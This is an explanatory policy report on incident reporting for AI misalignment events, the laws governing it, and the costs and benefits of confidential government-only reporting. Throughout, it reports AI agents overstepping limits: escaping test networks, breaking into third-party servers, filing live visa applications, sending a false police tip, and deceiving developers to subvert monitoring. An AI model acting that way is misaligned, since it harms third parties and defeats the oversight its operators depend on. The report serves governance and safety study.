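# Can AI developers learn from misalignment incidents that are reported only to government?

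## What it takes to learn from another organization's failure

Incident reporting means notifying an outside body, usually a regulator or a safety agency, when a product or an operation has failed or nearly failed. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear power plants have done it for decades, but companies that develop advanced AI models are newer to it. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require these companies to report certain serious incidents to a public authority. In October 2026, the White House added its own demand, as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Authorities often keep such reports confidential, so other companies may have the same weakness and no way to learn about it from the report.

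Suppose a developer tests a model on a network that is meant to have no internet access. The model finds a gap in the network's configuration, reaches the internet, and logs in to a stranger's server to finish its task. The developer tells a government office in confidence and closes the gap. A second developer bought its test network from the same supplier and has the same gap. The confidential report is not enough to get the second developer to close it, preferably before its own model reaches the internet. Either someone has to tell the second developer what went wrong, or the government office has to use what it knows to make every developer check its networks.

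### Incidents, near misses and vicarious learning

A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI system takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that break the limits set for it. Two examples from 2026:

- An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live US State Department website, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).
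- OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

This definition is close to that of a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published in October 2026. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. An agent's actions don't qualify if an attacker planted text that steered it, because the agencies regard those actions as instructed.

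Other definitions are based on harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that most of those meant for policy, including the EU AI Act's, cover only harm that has occurred. Such definitions might well exclude the visa applications, since the State Department processed none of them.

A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one, such as when the model finds the gap in the network and a monitor stops it there. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define it differently, as an event that could have done harm but did not, which would probably include the visa applications as well. Under either definition, near misses are valuable because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which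 less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

Vicarious learning occurs when an organization improves by learning from other organizations' experience rather than its own. This is attractive where failures are dangerous, because the organization can learn from a failure without suffering it. *No Firm Is an Island*, a paper in *Organization Science*, describes a parallel industry-wide process in which outside bodies draw lessons from a serious failure and then press every organization to change. A regulator, investigator or industry association that collects information about failures and passes on the lessons is an intermediary.

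Government-only reporting means reporting to a public body that does not pass the individual report to other companies or to the public. Other companies therefore have nothing to observe and cannot learn directly from the failure. The public body can still act on what it reads, and much of the case for government-only reporting depends on whether it does.

Reports to government are not usually meant to teach other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which goes one way from company to authority for awareness and oversight, from information sharing, which goes in many directions for collective learning. The Forum is an association of large AI developers that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping mandatory reporting narrow. However, Wei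 and Heim's study of nine safety-critical industries supports the distinction. They concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

### Five steps from one company to another

Wei and Heim take their model of safety learning from older industries. In it, a report leads to investigation and analysis, which lead to changes, and someone then monitors the effects of those changes. Learning from another company's failure takes an extra step. After the failure has been detected and reported and its causes analysed, someone has to pass the findings on to the company that could learn from them, which then has to act on them.

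No one can learn from an incident that goes undetected, including the developer where it happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Detection can also take months. Hoefer mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company didn't detect until late September. Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a developer whose first scan of its own records missed one of four. News of incidents elsewhere can help because a developer then knows what to look for. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that similar, previously unknown incidents were discovered at other firms soon after OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face.

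A developer that detects a failure and doesn't report it may well repair its own systems, but everyone else stays exposed and the authorities underestimate the problem. Sometimes the silence begins inside the company. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's account, an internal team noticed early warnings, but no adequate response followed. Sometimes the law does not require a report. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell short of the state's threshold, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) draws attention to this gap. Reporting can also create legal risk, because a frank report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or a prosecutor might find this just as valuable as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

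Even if a company reports an incident, an engineer at another company who learns only that "a model reached the internet" cannot tell whether the same thing could happen there. The cause might be a misconfigured network, a vague statement of which systems were in bounds, a training process that rewarded results however the model got them, or several of these at once, and each needs a different fix. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework that sorts the causes of agent incidents into features of the system (such as its training data), features of the context (such as the tools it can use), and errors (such as misreading a request). Investigators need activity logs to tell which of these apply.

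First explanations can also be wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a developer that at first attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. Some weeks later, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased. A second developer that had seen only the first explanation would have tightened its test networks and perhaps left its training unchanged.

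Confidentiality most directly affects the next step, passing the analysis on to other companies. Without it, each company with the same flaw has to discover it separately, possibly by having the same accident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says companies now learn things such as failure modes and operational lessons in isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, finds that current reporting regimes do not reliably turn incidents into improvements across the industry. The US government has not settled how to share this information either, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes incident information sharing among the areas for future work.

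*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that organizations learn from a biased sample of other organizations, because the failed ones have disappeared and the business press prefers successes. Keeping incidents confidential could have a similar effect. A developer that sees its competitors run agents with little supervision, and never hears about the times it went badly, may think the practice is safer than it is.

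Finally, the second developer has to change something. Many lessons may be lost at this step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, states that "only a small fraction" of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or correction. The true share is presumably higher, since companies may fix things without announcing it, but nobody outside them can say by how much.

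A literature review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues, which the Stockholm School of Economics summarized in *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020), traces learning from failure to opportunity, motivation and ability. Another company's report supplies only the opportunity, so a company that has heard about a flaw may still leave it in place. The review also describes "spurious successes", in which a faulty process happens to end well. The second developer in the example is having one, because its network has the gap but no model has found it yet. Its clean record looks like evidence that nothing needs fixing.

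News of an incident also has to reach the right people inside the company. *Ideology in Vicarious Learning Related Communication*, a study in business history, notes that organizations observe through individuals, who usually have to tell their colleagues what they saw. If a report stops at the legal department, the engineers who configure the test network can't learn from it.

Losses along the chain multiply. If each of the five steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, a lesson would get through about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making the passing-on step perfect would raise this to about two in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The numbers are invented, and the steps are not really independent, because a company that expects publicity may report less or investigate more carefully. But the arithmetic is a reason not to expect too much from openness alone, and not to blame confidentiality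 for every lost lesson.

### Four levels of visibility

How much the second developer can learn depends on what leaves the government office, or what the first developer publishes itself.

| Level | What others can see | What the second developer learns in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Government-only | Nothing about the individual case | Nothing, unless the office issues a rule or a warning |
| Aggregated summary | Counts or categories of incidents, with no account of any single one | That models got out of test networks some number of times this year |
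| Anonymized case report | An account of one incident and its causes, without the reporter's identity | Which gap the model used and how to close it |
| Named public disclosure | The account together with the company's name | The same, and whom to ask for more |

For an engineer, the big difference is between the summary and the case report. A count of escapes might persuade the second developer to take them more seriously, but that developer would still have to find the gap unaided. Adding the company's name matters less technically, but it lets outsiders question the company and compare its account with other evidence, such as logs from the owner of the server that the model broke into. It also exposes the company to customers, journalists and courts, which is why the anonymized version is so appealing.

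The word "confidential" causes confusion because it can mean hidden from the public, hidden from competitors, or both. Government-only reporting hides the individual case from both. Peer-only sharing, in which companies in an industry circulate incident reports among themselves, hides it only from the public. The Frontier Model Forum has roughly this kind of arrangement. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share certain information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and a pilot of the arrangement has run among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. A company can also do something close to the reverse by telling the public that an incident happened while withholding technical details that a competitor could use.

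In Wei and Heim's framework, "open", "confidential" and "anonymous" describe who knows the reporter's identity. How the recipient uses the contents is a separate choice. A system could therefore be confidential in their sense and still send the whole industry an account of every incident, with the names removed. An anonymized case report can go to peers only or to everyone. So a promise of confidentiality alone does not determine whether the second developer will hear about the gap.

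### The available evidence

Legal texts, theory and accident statistics each answer part of the question. Legal texts show what an authority may or must pass on, but not what companies do with it. Theory can predict how confidentiality changes companies' willingness to report, but the predictions depend on assumptions about the companies. Statistics from railroads, coal mines and spaceflight come closer to measuring learning, since they can show whether an organization has fewer accidents after others have had theirs. However, those accidents were mostly public knowledge, so a fall in the accident rate is weak evidence that organizations can learn from failures known only to a government office.

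Case histories trace a lesson step by step and can show where it was lost. However, people write them about memorable disasters more often than about warnings that worked. Collecting many cases helps somewhat. *Businesses can benefit from failure* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2000) describes a review by Anne Miner and colleagues of about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories. They found that individual organizations sometimes learn from the failures of others, but this finding does not explain why only some do. Evaluations of confidential reporting systems address secrecy more directly, but those systems generally send lessons back to the industry, which government-only reporting by definition does not do case by case.

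The record of AI incidents is the most relevant evidence, but also the shortest. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026, warn that their sample contains only events that somebody both observed and disclosed, and that for nearly all of them the number of uneventful runs is unknown. Such a sample necessarily excludes incidents reported only to government. A clean test would report some incidents only to a government office, circulate similar ones in full, and compare how many other developers fixed the flaw in each case. No regulator is likely to run this test, because there are so few companies at the frontier and serious incidents are at stake.

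## What current reporting rules let AI developers see

Whether the second developer hears about the gap in its test network depends partly on what the law requires the first developer to report and what it allows the recipient to do with the report. Current rules vary widely in which incidents they cover, but none in force guarantees other developers an account of any individual incident.

### California's SB 53

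California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Its incident reports are therefore intended for officials to read.

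The reporting duty falls on frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is a small group. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known members, OpenAI and xAI, in January 2026, though the number has presumably risen since. They must report any "critical safety incident". An analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds:

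- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

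A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types. These types include an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control.

The first developer in the example would probably have nothing to report. Its model reached the internet and logged in to a stranger's server, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category doesn't require an injury, but a model that finds an open route and takes it has not necessarily deceived anyone. Most near misses are even further from the reporting threshold. The committee notes that late amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

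None of the real breakouts up to this point in 2026 has clearly met the reporting threshold, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), *AI Goes Off Script*. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did not meet it, according to the state's response in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A company could still have filed a confidential report under the deception category without anyone outside knowing. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law after the governor vetoed a broader one. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

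A developer must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the time runs from discovery, a developer that is slow to detect an incident does not miss the deadline. If the law had covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic detected it, about two months after the event.

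A report can satisfy the law without explaining what caused the incident or how it was fixed. Cal OES is only required to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Even if an engineer at another company read the report, they might not be able to tell which gap the model had used.

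Other AI developers are unlikely to see an incident report filed under SB 53. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to obtain them. Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They need no specific grounds to do so, but they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Other developers are not among the listed recipients. A federal agency that received a report might warn them, but SB 53 does not require it to. SB 53 leaves the company involved free to publish its own account.

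The victim of an incident can also file a report, since Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites confidential submissions from the public as well as from developers. This could help with incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Other developers can expect an aggregated summary from the state. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No such report was on the Cal OES page in August 2026, and none was due. The first report may contain little, because Cal OES will have few incidents to aggregate if no breakout met the threshold. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the year was safe.

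Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which might well include the details of an unrepaired gap in a network. Because the summaries are annual, an incident that Cal OES reviews in February 2027 might not appear in one until January 2028. By then, the second developer could have run its own models on the faulty network for most of a year.

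SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also publish summaries of risk assessments when they release a model. They don't have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Late amendments to the bill removed that requirement, and developers now send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead, by default every three months. Competitors can therefore read how a developer plans to respond to an incident, but not what happened when it had one. They also can't read its assessment of the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, although many of the 2026 incidents happened before release.

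LawAI finds that Cal OES, which receives developers' reports, lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Cal OES could presumably still issue a general warning, but it would need staff who can tell an ordinary misconfiguration from a new kind of failure. LawAI advises that both offices get access to specialized expertise.

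SB 53 also protects employees who tell the authorities that their company failed to report a critical safety incident. The state may learn more as a result, but the public records exemption also covers employees' reports under the act, so competitors see no more than before.

California could also receive fewer reports because SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard, and does so, complies with this part of SB 53 even if the federal standard doesn't require a report to California. Incidents handled this way might never appear in the state's annual summary. Designation could also give federal guidance some legal force, because a developer that declared it would follow the guidance and then didn't would violate California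 law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that the two laws define an incident in essentially the same way as California. Officials will therefore hear sooner about the same narrow class of events. New York's officials may also depend more on the company's own account, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists RAISE among the few frameworks without whistleblower protections.

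A short deadline helps stop harm that is still under way, but it is less useful for learning. Three days after discovering an incident, a company may know what its model did but not why, and its first explanation may be wrong. Other developers would learn more from a later, fuller account. Neither law is in force yet, so neither has produced anything for other developers to read.

### The European Union

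European rules require much more detail. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it and a final report within 60 days after that.

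These reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. This is close to what an engineer at another company would want to know. But the reports go to the authorities, and GovAI finds that the EU regime requires neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. Of the five steps between one company's failure and another's fix, the Code covers detection, reporting and analysis in some depth but largely omits the other two.

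Signatories also have to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases as part of tracking serious incidents. Staff who do this will presumably notice other companies' failures as well as their own, but only those that somebody has made public, not those reported only to the AI Office.

It is also uncertain how many misalignment incidents the EU duty covers. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta report that this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

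OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office even though it may not have been required to. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's law doesn't clearly provide for this much scrutiny, and the investigation may uncover facts that the first report left out. How much other developers learn from it depends on whether the Office publishes its findings. The more immediate effect may be that companies become less willing to report, because OpenAI's report led to an investigation.

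### US federal guidance

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. The most detailed federal text is guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its definitions are much broader than those in the state laws. They apply during development and evaluation as well as use, require no outside harm, and include near misses, so they would cover both the escape in the example and the version in which a monitor stops it.

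The agencies distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target information or a computer system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a third party's server. But an agent can also cause a control incident by making an unauthorized payment without breaching any computer. A company that sends its security team only reports of intrusions would miss that incident.

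A press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the full document does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might leave out events it had contained, even though the full document includes them.

The ten practices are voluntary. The last three concern reporting:

- coordinate with affected parties (practice 8)
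- notify government (practice 9)
- share information publicly (practice 10)

Listing these separately suggests that the agencies don't regard notifying government as a substitute for telling everyone else. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies and calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. A developer that followed all of this would have the material for a useful case report, but could still keep that report to itself.

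The guidance also shows, on a small scale, how a public body can pass on a lesson without describing any single case. It advises developers to restrict agents' network access, where possible to a strict list of permitted destinations, and to route any necessary access through a monitored gateway. It also tells them to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A second developer that took this advice might close its gap without hearing about the first developer's escape. It would still have to find that particular flaw in its supplier's network through its own checks.

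However, this is weak evidence that confidential reports are enough. Several incidents were already public when the agencies published their advice in October 2026, so the advice may draw little on what companies had told government privately.

### The White House task force

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, told AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. The demand therefore has no statutory deadline or definition, and developers have to guess what would happen if they ignored it.

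The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. This covers more than the control incidents in the agencies' guidance, because a jailbreak is usually something a person does to a model. As Stan describes the plan, companies would send information to the government. It is unsettled whether the government will share any of it with other companies. The task force gave itself 120 days from that meeting, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

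Accounts disagree about how far the task force went in November on incentives for reporting. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a November 12 meeting about how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Members also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers, which cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. By this account, the task force discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule or new legal protection.

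Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, goes further. According to Emergent, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent dates the meeting to Thursday, November 14, but that Thursday was the 12th. The Reuters account deserves more weight. Even if Emergent is right, developers can't rely on the advice as they could on a safe harbour written into law, because each agency would still decide whether and how to follow it.

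Advice to federal agencies also would not protect a company from states or private plaintiffs. On November 16, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack. State officials had earlier decided that the same incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. A developer's lawyers might conclude that a company can be sued over an incident it was not required to report.

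The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the government, and it shields specified kinds of sharing from liability. The act is due to lapse on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even if Congress renews it, it probably suits some misalignment incidents better than others. A gap in a test network is an ordinary security weakness and might well qualify as a threat indicator. A training process that rewards results regardless of how the model achieves them is harder to fit into that category, although another developer may need to know about it just as much.

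### The regimes compared

Outsiders learned most of what they know about the 2026 incidents from other sources. GovAI points out that the public heard of them through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Some of these disclosures were late. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

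The table leaves out what companies choose to publish on their own and shows only what each regime provides for.

| Regime | Government-only | Aggregated summary | Anonymized case report | Named public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mandatory within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Annual, from January 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Mandatory within 72 hours, from 2027 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
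| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Mandatory without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No routine sharing of lessons required | No routine sharing of lessons required | No routine sharing of lessons required |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Voluntary (practice 9) | Not among the ten practices | Not among the ten practices | Voluntary (practice 10) |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demanded since October 2026; system still in design | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

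## Theoretical arguments for and against confidentiality

Under most of these rules, incident reports go to a government office, which does not share them. Defenders expect companies to tell the office more if nobody else can read the reports. Critics answer that the information won't reach other developers, who, unlike the office, have test networks to repair.

### The case for government-only reporting

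Suppose the first developer has to explain how its model reached the internet. A useful explanation might mention that an engineer noticed odd traffic in the spring, nobody followed it up, and the team had put off checking the supplier's configuration. If the explanation will be public, the company's lawyers will want to cut it to a few sentences that a plaintiff can't use, and they might prefer that nobody investigate too closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites evidence of this from cyber insurance, where insurers and policyholders who want to limit their liability sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and conceal findings that could have prevented the next breach.

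Bad press has a similar effect, and it can hurt the most open companies the most. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that come forward will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A reader who sees three incidents from one developer and none from another may conclude that the first is less safe, when it may only be more candid. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that confidential reviews make developers less averse to scrutiny. However, it covers third-party reviews of a company's internal governance, so it supports the argument about incident reports only indirectly.

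Companies still have reason to keep quiet when reports are confidential, because the office that receives a report may itself be able to penalize them, and current US rules offer little firm protection against that. Who receives the report may affect candour as much as whether it stays secret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants proposed safe harbours instead, so that a developer could disclose a danger before it had a fix.

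Companies also worry about trade secrets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to tell government authorities about a dangerous model, but "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures" and to considerations about proprietary information. The evaluators gave this developer half marks for information sharing because its wording was vague. A company that attaches such conditions to telling a government will presumably tell its competitors less.

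In the example, the gap in the supplier's network is unlikely to be the first developer's trade secret. But if the model went through the gap because of how the developer had trained it, a complete analysis would have to describe that training, which competitors would want to know about. Trade secrecy may therefore block the explanations that other companies are least able to work out for themselves.

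A detailed report could also help attackers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models from different developers may share the same vulnerability, so a public account of one failure might contain a method that works on the others. The workshop participants favored sharing general insights widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to restrict who gets the details, or to delay publication until other developers have fixed the vulnerability, but it is a poor reason never to tell those developers, since their systems would remain exposed to anyone who found the vulnerability independently.

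Finally, a central office can see patterns across companies that no single company can. If six developers each have one escape a year through the same supplier's networks, each knows only of its own, but the office has six reports about the same supplier. Hoefer adds that many reports together can show which safeguards tend to catch failures, and which events look alarming in evaluation but rarely progress toward harm. The reports have to be comparable, though. Sidhu and colleagues write that such analysis needs a common taxonomy and reporting system, and that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk.

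The argument about patterns supports collecting reports in one place, but it doesn't by itself support keeping them secret. If the collection were public, everyone could see the same six cases. Secrecy helps only if the office would otherwise have received fewer reports, so this argument depends on the one about candour.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to confidentiality is that the developers who could fix the flaw never hear of it. Arnold and Llerena regard this as a waste of money, because most of the cost of reporting comes from generating the information, not sharing it. If a report goes only to a state agency with limited authority, society bears that cost but misses most of the benefit. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to inform vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public, although they accept that the worries about intellectual property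 and hazardous information are real.

The office could act on the report itself, but only if it has the skill. To warn the second developer, an official would have to recognize that the escape came from a supplier's configuration rather than a one-off mistake, find out who else uses that supplier, and describe the gap well enough for an engineer to locate it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states often have the resources or expertise to handle the most serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them.

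Outsiders can supply some of the missing skill if they know about the incident. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach, employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and online skeptics discussed it in public. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what the prompts rewarded, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. When a report is confidential, such questions come up only if an official thinks of them.

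An official may also have little motive to pass a lesson on, because nobody notices when a warning prevents an accident. But if the warning reveals a trade secret, or lets competitors guess who reported, the company will complain and others may stop reporting. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute of this kind. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws, had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and then cut its ties with CERT. Officials who remember such disputes may withhold reports even where the law lets them share.

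Confidential storage isn't perfectly safe either. Gal-Or and Ghose also mention a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

### Wrong lessons from hidden failures

Secrecy can mislead a company as well as leave it uninformed. The biased sample that Denrell described in 2003 makes risky practices look better than they are. Risky strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results, while cautious ones produce average results. Companies with very bad results close or change course, so they drop out of the sample. Among those that remain, risk-taking is correlated with success, even if it made no difference on average across all the companies that started out.

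Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces the idea to a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

Hiding AI incidents from other developers could make loose supervision look faster than it is. Suppose ten projects supervise their agents closely and take ten weeks each. Another ten supervise their agents loosely. Seven of these finish in six weeks, but the other three each have an incident that adds 20 weeks of repairs to those six. Loose supervision therefore takes 12 weeks on average, two weeks longer than close supervision. But a competitor that hears only about the seven projects without incidents will think loose supervision takes six weeks, and may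 well relax its own supervision.

The parallel with Denrell's argument isn't exact, because a developer that has an incident usually survives and knows what happened, so only its competitors get a distorted picture. They could correct it from an aggregated summary, without reading case reports. For example, the government office could publish that three in ten loosely supervised projects had an incident and that none of the closely supervised ones did. But the summary would also have to count the projects without incidents, and incident reports alone don't contain that number.

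Developers may fail to learn from an incident even with better information about it. According to Krakovsky, Denrell considers psychological bias a more insidious problem than missing data, because people call a risky decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. The second developer could read a full account of the escape and decide that the first developer had been careless in a way that the second never would be.

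Even a long record without incidents is an unreliable sign of skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the average skill of the survivors first rises and eventually falls. A developer that copies whichever other developer has gone longest without an incident might therefore be copying one that was just lucky.

### When competitors share on their own

If AI companies can learn so much from each other's failures, competitors might exchange incident reports without a regulator. Economists have modelled a similar choice in computer security, where companies decide whether to share information about breaches.

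Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms, *i* and *j*. Firm *i* loses *Lᵢ* if someone breaches its data. It spends *xᵢ* on security and shares a portion *θᵢ* of the resulting knowledge, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The probability of a breach, *Pᵢ*, falls as the firm spends more and as it receives more from its partner. The firm chooses its spending to minimize its total expected cost:

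*Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) · Lᵢ + xᵢ*

It keeps spending until one more dollar would save only a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an outside body can force both firms to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner is as good as a dollar of the firm's own spending. If each firm would have spent $10 million alone, and each now shares half of what it knows, each spends about $6.7 million and gets about $3.3 million's worth of knowledge from its partner. Both are as secure as before for a third less money.

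Under other assumptions, sharing can raise or lower security. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm cuts its own spending by more than sharing makes up for. But enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost. The two firms still spend less than would be best for them jointly, because neither counts the benefit to the other. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to read other companies' analyses might investigate its own incidents less thoroughly.

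The result changes if each firm decides for itself how much to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will then share anything. When one firm shares more, its partner relies on that knowledge and spends less, so the partner has less to share in return. If the partner already shares nothing, a firm loses nothing by sharing but has no reason to do so. The model leaves out reputation and any profit from a rival's breach, which would make sharing even less attractive. Consistent with this result, about 48% of respondents to a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite said that their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said that it notified an industry sharing center.

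In this model, government-only reporting forces a developer to tell the office but leaves *θ*, the portion that reaches the other developer, at zero. The model therefore supports requiring companies to share with each other, but not a duty to report only to the office.

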